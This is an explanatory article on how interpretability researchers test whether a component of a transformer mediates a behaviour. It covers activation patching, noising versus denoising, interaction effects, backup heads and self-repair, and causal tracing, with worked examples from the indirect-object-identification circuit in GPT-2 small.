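# How to tell whether a located component of a neural network really mediates a behaviour

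## What it means for a component to mediate a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal computations of a neural network produce its behaviour. Much of the work consists of locating the parts of the network that produce a particular behaviour, such as naming the city where a landmark stands. The standard tool is intervention, in which a researcher changes one internal part while the network runs and checks whether the output changes. If it does, that part becomes a candidate for *mediating* the behaviour. A part mediates a behaviour when some of the input's effect on the output passes through it.

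If changing a component changes the output, the component is only a candidate mediator, because the output can change for other reasons. A language model has a vast number of internal values, and a large enough change to many of them will shift the answer. Some of these values play no part in the answer when the model runs normally, so a test for mediation has to distinguish them from the values that do.

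### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and one MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, which is a small feed-forward network). An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over the tokens so far and brings over a transformed version of the vectors at the heavily weighted tokens. Researchers say that the head "attends" to those tokens. An MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately.

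Heads and MLP blocks do not replace the vector. They add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer L, leaving aside some rescaling steps, as

h_L = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to L,

where h_0 is the starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of the attention heads and MLP blocks. This running sum is the *residual stream*. Every component reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these into probabilities for the next token.

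Intervention is practical because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so a researcher can overwrite one term and leave the others as they were. But later components read the altered stream and may respond to it, so part of any measured effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing (an interaction effect).

### One activation patch, step by step

A competent model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The two prompts are almost identical except for the landmark. Activation patching, which some papers call an interchange intervention, uses that difference. The recipe below follows the recommendations in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024).

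1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and save its activations, the internal values that it computes along the way.
2. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and note the logits for "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt again, but at one site (say, the residual stream after layer 5, at the token "in") overwrite the activation with the value from the Colosseum run.
4. Let all later layers compute as usual from the altered state, and read the two logits again.
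5. Repeat at other layers, positions and components, to get a map of where the swap matters.

The usual measure is the *logit difference*, the score of the correct answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the untouched Eiffel Tower run gives "Paris" 16 and "Rome" 10, a difference of 6, and the patched run gives them 13 and 12, a difference of 1. The effect of the patch is then 6 − 1 = 5. Components that raise both cities' scores equally don't affect this measure. But it can change because the wrong answer's score fell, even if the right answer's score didn't rise, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the separate scores too.

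Here the Eiffel Tower prompt is the *clean input*, the one that elicits the behaviour of interest, and the Colosseum prompt is the *corrupted input*. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run, as above, is called *noising* and tests what breaks the behaviour. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run is called *denoising* and tests what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a positive result in one does not imply a positive result in the other.

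*Ablation* needs no matched prompt. The researcher replaces the activation with a value meant to remove its information, such as zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from a random input. Ablation is less selective than patching. A patch from the Colosseum prompt changes the landmark but preserves the information that the sentence is in English and asks for a place, whereas setting an activation to zero removes everything the component was contributing.

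### The worked example: indirect object identification

A small task called *indirect object identification*, or IOI, recurs throughout this literature. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs this task. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

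A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and saying the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that a set of 26 attention heads does roughly this. They found the heads by working backwards from the logits with *path patching*, a variant of activation patching that changes a head's output only along the route to a chosen receiver and holds the other heads fixed. This separates a head's direct influence from its influence through other heads. Their corrupted inputs used the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name repeated.

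| Group | Heads | What the heads do in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" with the help of the previous-token heads, and produce much the same signal by another route |
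| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", pick up that signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (the S stands for subject) |
| Name movers | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names like the name movers, but lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Do little of this normally, but take over when a researcher ablates the name movers |

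A *circuit* is such a subset of components and connections, together with the claim that it carries out a behaviour. This one includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks intact in every experiment, and they report that GPT-2 small cannot do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first layer are removed, so by their own account the 26 heads cannot do it alone. The task is still a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it because GPT-2 small gets only some of the prompts right and because the single-token answer is easy to score.

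### Control, use and computation

Suppose that patching head 9.6 (head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero, and one of the name movers) lowers the logit difference. A researcher might draw at least three conclusions from this result, some better supported than others.

- Control: changing this head's output changes the model's answer.
- Use: on ordinary sentences, with nobody intervening, the model gets its answer partly through this head.
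- Computation: the head computes a stated variable, for instance the name that occurs only once.

The patch shows that the component can control the behaviour on the prompts tested. Mediation, as defined above, also requires that the model normally uses the component to produce the behaviour. An intervention may push a component to values it never takes on real text, or activate a *dormant pathway*, a route to the output that natural inputs leave inactive. In both cases, the change in the answer is weak evidence of how the model normally produces it.

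Runs without any intervention provide evidence that the model uses the name movers. Wang and colleagues found that on ordinary IOI sentences, these heads place an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, and that the more a head attends to a name, the more it raises that name's score (a correlation above 0.81). The researchers also tested the wider account by changing only the text. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name repeats, repeating the other name should make it err more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model scored the wrong name higher 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. The result supports the idea that GPT-2 small relies on duplication, but it is weaker evidence for the role of the particular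 heads. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the extra "Mary", which the circuit account had not covered, and the researchers concede that someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit.

Claims of computation are harder again, because a component can matter to an answer while carrying something other than what its label suggests. The S-inhibition heads show the problem well. They turn attention away from "John", but they could do so by passing on the name itself or by passing on the position where it first occurred. One patch that changes both cannot separate these. So Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences that changed the two signals independently:

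| Position signal | Name signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Original | Unrelated name | 2.45 |
| Inverted | Original | −0.99 |
| Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 |

Across all six combinations the researchers tried, the logit difference was close to 2.31 × P + 0.99 × N, where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and N is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted name. The mean error was 7% of the baseline. Both signals therefore affect the logit difference, and position has the larger effect. This is far better evidence about content than a single drop in the score, because the experiment could have had the opposite result. The researchers do not claim to know exactly what the position signal is, but their best guess is the distance between the two occurrences of the name.

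### What evidence each claim needs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions onto a ladder with three rungs. *Association* is about whether A goes along with B, and *intervention* is about whether changing A changes B. The *counterfactual* rung is about whether, given what happened in a particular case, B would have been different if A had been. Evidence from a lower rung does not settle a question on a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to interpretability and argue that researchers routinely make claims one rung above their evidence.

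Joshi and colleagues' example of association is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read some property off a model's activations. If a probe recovers the sentiment of a text from layer 12 with 92% accuracy, an outside classifier can extract that information, but the model may not use it. Activation patching counts as intervention, because the experimenter sets the activation's value. If patching head 9.6 changes the answer, then intervening there alters IOI behaviour under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues say this does not show that head 9.6 is *the* mechanism, because other routes may exist.

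On the counterfactual rung, the question is whether a model that has just answered "Paris" to the Eiffel Tower prompt would have answered "Rome" if layer 5 had held its value from the Colosseum prompt. In Pearl's scheme, answering this takes three steps: infer the background factors behind this particular run, change the one variable, and compute forward while keeping those factors fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that ordinary patching performs only the change and lacks the structural model of the variables that the other two steps require.

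That seems too strict when the question is what would have happened had a particular activation vector been different. A transformer with a fixed input and no random sampling has no hidden background factors. The prompt and the weights determine every activation, so the patched run shows what would have happened. The objection still applies when the claim concerns a variable such as "location", because the patch doesn't show that the swapped vector represents location and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

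On this reading, intervention alone can show that a component controls a behaviour. Showing that the network uses the component also requires observing normal runs, to check that the component is active and can affect the output through the same route when nobody intervenes. Showing that the component computes a particular variable requires naming that variable, changing it separately from other variables that could explain the behaviour, and predicting the network's answers in advance.

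The word "mediates" does not clearly belong to one rung of the causal ladder. Joshi and colleagues treat "key mediator" as a counterfactual claim when they discuss circuits, but they class the verb "mediates" as interventional language in their survey of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. About half of those claims (47 to 54%, depending on how conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are coded) allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. Language models coded the claims and agreed with one another only moderately, so the figure is rough. It also measures how the claims were worded, not whether the findings are wrong.

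### Five criteria

Researchers test these claims against a handful of criteria:

- Necessity: the behaviour weakens when the component loses its clean activation.
- Sufficiency: the behaviour returns when the component alone gets its clean activation back in a corrupted run.
- Specificity: the intervention moves the target behaviour much more than it moves others.
- Consistency: the effect keeps its size across paraphrases and other changes that should not matter.
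- Natural activity: the intervention keeps the model within the range of states that ordinary inputs produce.

Researchers use "necessity" and "sufficiency" in different ways. Heimersheim and Nanda test necessity by noising, while Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual matter and noising as a practical step towards establishing it. "Sufficiency" has two meanings even within the survey by Barez and colleagues. One is the denoising test given above. The other test replaces the activations of everything *except* the component and measures how much of the behaviour survives, which is much harder to pass. Researchers mostly apply this second test to whole circuits, where it yields a faithfulness score. A late component can pass the denoising test merely because its clean activation already contains the results of everything computed before it.

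Natural activity separates components the model uses to produce a behaviour from those that can merely control it, and it is the hardest criterion to check. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patches between matched prompts tend to disturb a model less than ablations do, because the inserted value comes from a real input. But the patch can still create a combination of states that ordinary text may never produce. After the patch at layer 5, the final position holds a state from the Colosseum prompt while earlier positions still hold states from the Eiffel Tower prompt, and later attention heads read both.

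## What a patching effect measures, and how redundancy distorts it

In a patched run, one component holds its value from one prompt while the rest of the model computes from another. *Causal mediation analysis*, the branch of statistics that separates the pathways through which a treatment affects an outcome, has a notation for such runs. Let a be the clean input, a′ the corrupted input, M the component and Y the output measure, here the logit difference. Y(a) is the output of an ordinary clean run. Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on the clean input with M set to its corrupted value, and Y(a′, M(a)) is the output on the corrupted input with M set to its clean value.

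### Noising, denoising and the gap between them

Two ordinary runs and two patched runs are enough to compute everything in this table.

| Quantity | Formula | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(a) − Y(a′) | Change the whole input |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | Noise M |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | Denoise M |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | Change the input but hold M at its corrupted value |
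| Interaction (INT) | Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′) | Combine all four runs |

Adding and cancelling terms gives two identities:

NIE = PIE + INT

TE = PIE + PDE + INT

Noising and denoising effects therefore differ by exactly the interaction, the part of a component's effect that depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted input. In the hypothetical Eiffel Tower example, the patch cut the logit difference from 6 to 1, which gives an NIE of 5. Measuring the PIE would require the opposite patch.

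Researchers use these names differently. Pearl (2001) defined the natural indirect effect with everything except the mediator in the baseline state, so his NIE is the PIE in this table. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele uses the names as they appear here. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), a study of interaction effects in transformers, does the same. The "pure" effect is no truer than the other, since the PIE describes what a component does in corrupted surroundings and the NIE describes what it does in clean ones.

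### Heads that duplicate each other and heads that need each other

Suppose a model has only two heads, each of which outputs 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. What a patch to one head shows depends on how the model combines them:

| Model's output | NIE (noise one head) | PIE (denoise one head) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of the two | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | −1 |
| Minimum of the two | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | +1 |
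| Sum of the two | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 |

With the maximum, either head is enough. Noising one head has no effect and denoising one fully restores the behaviour, so a researcher who only noised heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters. With the minimum, the model needs both heads, so a researcher who only denoised them one at a time would miss both. Heimersheim and Nanda call these cases OR gates and AND gates. They associate OR gates with redundant backup heads, and AND gates with a later head that depends on an earlier one.

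The effects of single heads also do not add up to the total effect. The total effect is 1 for both the maximum and the minimum, but the two NIEs sum to 0 for the maximum and 2 for the minimum. Each head has a single effect that is the same in both directions only when the model adds the heads' outputs together.

### Why every component has a bypass

In real transformers, this problem affects every component, because none is the only route from input to output. Patching a head replaces only that head's term in the residual stream. The stream from earlier layers and the outputs of the other heads in the same layer still come from the input being run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these unpatched contributions the component's *bypass*. Later layers apply nonlinear operations to the sum of the component's output and its bypass, so their response to a change in one depends on the other.

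The size of the interaction has a useful bound. Let δ_M be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, δ_B the same difference for the bypass, and Ψ the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the final output measure. Then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B, and |INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖.

Here ∇²Ψ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how curved Ψ is, and H̄ is its average over the region between the four runs. Second derivatives appear because INT is a difference of differences, the effect of moving M when the bypass is clean minus the effect when it is corrupted. For example, suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 0, the output is its square, and the component and the bypass each add 1. The four runs give 0, 1, 1 and 4, so INT is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. If each adds only 0.5, the runs give 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, and INT falls to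 0.5.

The interaction is zero if the input change leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged, or if the downstream computation simply adds their effects. The effects do add in most of the small transformers compiled from known programs, but they may not in a trained language model. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values, the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the formula suggests it should when the bypass change is fixed.

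### How far the two rankings diverge

Interpretability researchers mostly use patching to rank components, so it matters whether noising and denoising rank them in the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed both effects for every attention head on several tasks and compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In the Greater-Than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

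| Task | Model | Difference between clean and corrupted prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | The names trade places | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
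| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

The choice of direction hardly matters for the closest prompt pairs, but for more distant pairs it changes which heads appear important, and more so in the larger models. The correlation includes many heads with near-zero effects, whose order is of little interest, so the disagreements about particular heads are more informative.

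Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts for GPT-2 small, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The table gives each head's mean effect on the logit difference, with its rank among all 144 heads in brackets (1 is the most positive effect).

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
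| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Restoring head 9.9 alone in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head does, but corrupting it in a clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294. Corrupting head 9.6, a name mover, even improves the model's answer slightly, so a ranking by noising puts it third from the bottom. A ranking by absolute effect size would put it near the top, but with the sign of a head that hurts the task.

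Each patching direction underrates some heads. Noising underrates the four of the eight backup name movers that behave much like ordinary name movers, which rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE. Denoising underrates the early heads that detect the repeated name. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are in the top 26 by NIE, but only head 5.5 is by PIE. This fits how the circuit works, since these heads help by steering the name movers away from "John". The corrupted prompt contains three other names, so the restored signal has no choice between Mary and John to influence.

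The PIE also varies a lot across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation is larger than its mean.

### When ablating more does less damage

If single effects do not add up, neither do the effects of sets. For two components A and B,

effect of noising both = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B),

where the last term is the *cross-interaction*. It has the opposite sign from INT in the two-head examples. When either head is enough, the cross-interaction is +1, because noising both costs 1 although noising each alone costs nothing. For larger sets, there is a term for every pair, every triple and so on.

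MLP blocks overlap in this way in the Greater-Than task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating one early MLP block of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating only the next block lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the separate effects.

Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit with corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and lowered it less than the circuit ablation did on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Ablating only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44, but the cross-interaction between the two sets is −2.52, so the total is 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52, or 3.68 after allowing for rounding.

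The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 once the circuit is ablated. If the clean logit difference was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues reported, ablating the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit, whereas ablating every head leaves the two names' logits nearly equal. A large knockout effect is a poor measure of how much of a mechanism a set of heads contains, because the remaining heads cause some of the drop once that set is removed.

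### Causes that hide each other

Philosophers had already met the same difficulty. Mueller (2024) borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock caused it. This is called *overdetermination*. In *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed.

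Standard ablation tests whether a behaviour would still have happened without one particular component, so it tends to miss redundant causes. Mueller classes backup heads as a case of preemption, because the main head's activity suppresses the backup. He argues that ablating one head at a time reveals the main head but not the backup, and that researchers can find the backup by ablating the main head first. However, if the backup fully made up for the loss of the main head, ablating one head at a time would miss the main head too.

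Mueller also recommends testing in both directions, by removing a component's activation when it is high and injecting a high activation when it is low. Noising and denoising do roughly this for matched prompts. If two components are each sufficient to produce the behaviour, injection can detect either one. But Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of components with the same job usually add together, so each one can still be detected. The MLP blocks in the Greater-Than task fit that description because they overlap only partially.

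With redundancy, a component can also affect a second component that affects the output, without affecting the output itself. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder did not cause the survival. Likewise, if one patch shows that component A changes component B, and another shows that B changes the output, it does not follow that A changes the output, because A might also trigger something that cancels B's effect.

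### Self-repair

Language models turned out to compensate for damage quite generally. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on prompts asking for facts. They measured how much each layer's output adds directly to the score of the model's top answer, and how much that score falls when they ablate the layer. Ablation should lower the score by at least the layer's direct contribution, since it also harms any later layer that relies on the ablated one. For most layers and prompts, the score fell by less than the direct contribution.

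The difference came from later layers. After the researchers ablated one attention layer, a slightly later one contributed more than before. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. These responses were strongest at middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly deletes activations and so encourages redundancy. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

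Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to single heads, ordinary text and several model families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so ablating a useful head raised the right answer's score.

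Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms that contribute to self-repair. First, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the rest is divided by a smaller number and contributes more to the logits. They estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they offer the figure only as a rough indication. The second mechanism is *anti-erasure*. Suppose a head adds x to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of the anti-erasure, but they differed from prompt to prompt, and the researchers doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

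### Dormant backups or standing counterweights

How to interpret an ablation depends on what the compensating part of the network does when nobody intervenes. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference, but ablating it lowers the logit difference by only 0.3. If a later neuron was already subtracting 0.7 and stops after the ablation, then 0.3 fairly measures the head's net effect in the unaltered model. If instead a backup head was doing nothing and adds 0.7 only after the ablation, then the original head was contributing the full 1.0, and the ablation badly understates its effect. The ablation result is the same in both cases, so the researcher also has to look at the clean run.

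In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) emphasise dormant backups. On their IOI prompts, removing all three name movers lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. They prove that, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same single-ablation effect of zero. They therefore ablate each head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and rank heads by how much their effect grows.

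This method ranked the eight documented backups well above other heads, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.941. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Removing other trios of heads whose loss did similar damage gave about 0.40, so the method was responding to the loss of the name movers in particular. Rescaling doesn't explain the result, because the AUC rose to 0.983 when Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation at its clean values. But a researcher has to supply the main heads, and the method has weaker support elsewhere. Across 12 tests on four kinds of IOI and repeated-text heads, the growth score agreed in sign with directly measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

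*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) presents the case for standing counterweights. The researchers asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' signal in steps, rather than deleting it, from its normal value through a neutral midpoint to the value for the opposite verdict. At each step, they measured how much various later units contributed to the right answer.

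A backup that switches on when the signal disappears should stay flat and then rise. Most of the units followed a straight line instead:

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is the dose (1 for the normal signal, 0 for the midpoint, −1 for the opposite value), E is the unit's contribution, "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and for 52 it was negative, meaning that the unit contributes more as the main signal weakens. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two further doses well, explaining 65 to 91% of the variance depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation releases opposition that was there from the start. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed a line, all with negative slopes.

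That is good evidence against a sudden switch on this task, though other smooth curves might fit as well, and the experiment covers only one kind of question with a one-word answer. The researchers also chose the later units because they write words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights among them is weak evidence about the rest of the model.

The IOI backup heads seem to lie between the two pictures. Gong and colleagues measured that they directly add 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers are removed, so they are neither inactive nor lowering the logit difference beforehand. Rushing and Nanda also found them copying names on more general text. "Backup" describes what these heads do on IOI prompts, and they may behave differently elsewhere.

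### Interaction as a warning sign

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report the interaction and learn from it, as epidemiologists do, rather than try to remove it. In one study they cite, drinking alcohol seemed to raise the risk of a stomach infection in younger people and lower it in older people. Averaging over both groups would hide this difference, which is the most interesting part of the result.

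No single number gives a head's effect free of interactions. Head 9.9 has a large effect in one setting and a small one in the other, and switching from NIE to PIE only replaces the problem of missing backups with that of missing early heads. Measuring INT takes only one more patched run per component, and a large value is a clear warning that "the effect of this head" is not well defined unless we specify what the rest of the model is doing.

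Inferring a head's *role* from the interaction is harder. Negative INT suggests redundancy, so the four backups that resemble name movers should matter more once the name movers are gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no change for three of them. Gong and colleagues treat all eight backups as compensating, but they ablate heads differently and measure changes in the whole output distribution, which may account for some of the disagreement. Positive INT is also ambiguous. It occurs both in the early heads that supply the S-inhibition heads with information and in the negative name movers, which lower the right answer's score partly because the S-inhibition heads are working. The signs could be matched to known roles because Wang and colleagues had already grouped the heads by function through manual analysis, which would not be available for a new model.

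A small interaction doesn't show that a head's measured effect is reliable either. Backup head 11.2 has an INT of just 0.002, but it lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 when the three name movers are ablated. INT misses this reversal because it compares only two settings, everything clean and everything corrupted. To find it, a researcher has to ablate the name movers first, and so must already suspect them.

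## How the corrupted input and the replacement value change the result

The corrupted input a researcher chooses determines what the rest of the model processes during a patch. It affects both the size of a component's effect and which information the experiment can locate.

### A patch traces only what differs

If a component produces the same output on both prompts, swapping that output changes nothing, however much the model relies on it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that process the politician's identity, but not those that make the model answer with a country, since those do the same thing on both.

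The IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" allows several corruptions:

| Corrupted prompt (shortened) | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary gave | The indirect object's name and its position | The two names, and the fact that one repeats |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | The indirect object's name | Its position, and the fact that a name repeats |
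| Alice and Bob … Carol gave | Every name, and no name repeats | The sentence template |

Swapping the two names throughout, as in the second row, produces another IOI problem with the other name as its answer. A head that signals only the position of the repeated name does the same thing on both prompts, so patching it has no effect. Using three unrelated names instead also removes the repetition, so patching can then reveal the heads that detect it.

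Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much the choice of corruption changes which attention heads are found. They denoised each head of GPT-2 small on 500 IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect on the logit difference was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect across heads.

| Corruption | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
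|---|---|---|
| The second "John" becomes "Mary" | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| The first two names become unrelated names | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

All nine heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, but only three appear in both rows. The heads found with the first corruption include three of the four S-inhibition heads and one name mover. Those found with the second include all three name movers but no S-inhibition heads. This makes sense because the second corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary". Restoring a name mover's output can bring "Mary" back, but restoring an S-inhibition head's output only turns attention away from other names.

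Some recent studies use more than one corruption. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting, alters "The number of a's in apple is" by changing either the word or the letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) swaps either the symbol or the content of the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Benchmarks usually require a single standard. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a benchmark that fixes the counterfactual for each input, which makes methods comparable but means their scores depend on those particular counterfactuals.

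### Causal tracing

Good matched prompts are not always easy to find. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, avoided the need for them by corrupting the prompt with random noise. Their method, *causal tracing*, looks for the states that matter when a model recalls a fact:

1. Run "The Space Needle is in downtown", save every activation, and note the probability of "Seattle".
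2. Run the prompt again, but add Gaussian noise to the embeddings (the starting vectors) of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings.
3. Run the noised prompt once more, but restore the saved state at one token and one layer, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Record how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers. Repeat for every token and layer, with ten samples of noise.

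Restoring a clean state in a noised run is a form of denoising, so it measures a pure indirect effect (PIE). Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state recovered much of the lost probability at two sites. One was the last token of the prompt in the late layers, which was expected because the model's output is computed from that position. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring the state after layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average.

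Meng and colleagues then restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. When they restored an early state but froze the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values, the early state lost its effect. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes its last token, and they then edited facts in those blocks.

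The MLP figure comes from restoring ten consecutive layers together, because restoring one MLP output at a time had a negligible effect. Individual facts also differed from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player".

The pattern held when Meng and colleagues changed the shape of the noise or corrupted an extra token, and they found similar sites in models with 6 and 20 billion parameters. But noise no larger than the natural spread of the embeddings hardly affected the answer, which left too little to restore. None of these checks compared noise with a real alternative prompt.

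### Noise against token replacement

Zhang and Nanda made that comparison with 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto. The two prompts in a pair had the same number of tokens. In GPT-2 XL, restoring five MLP blocks at a time produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a barely noticeable one with token replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

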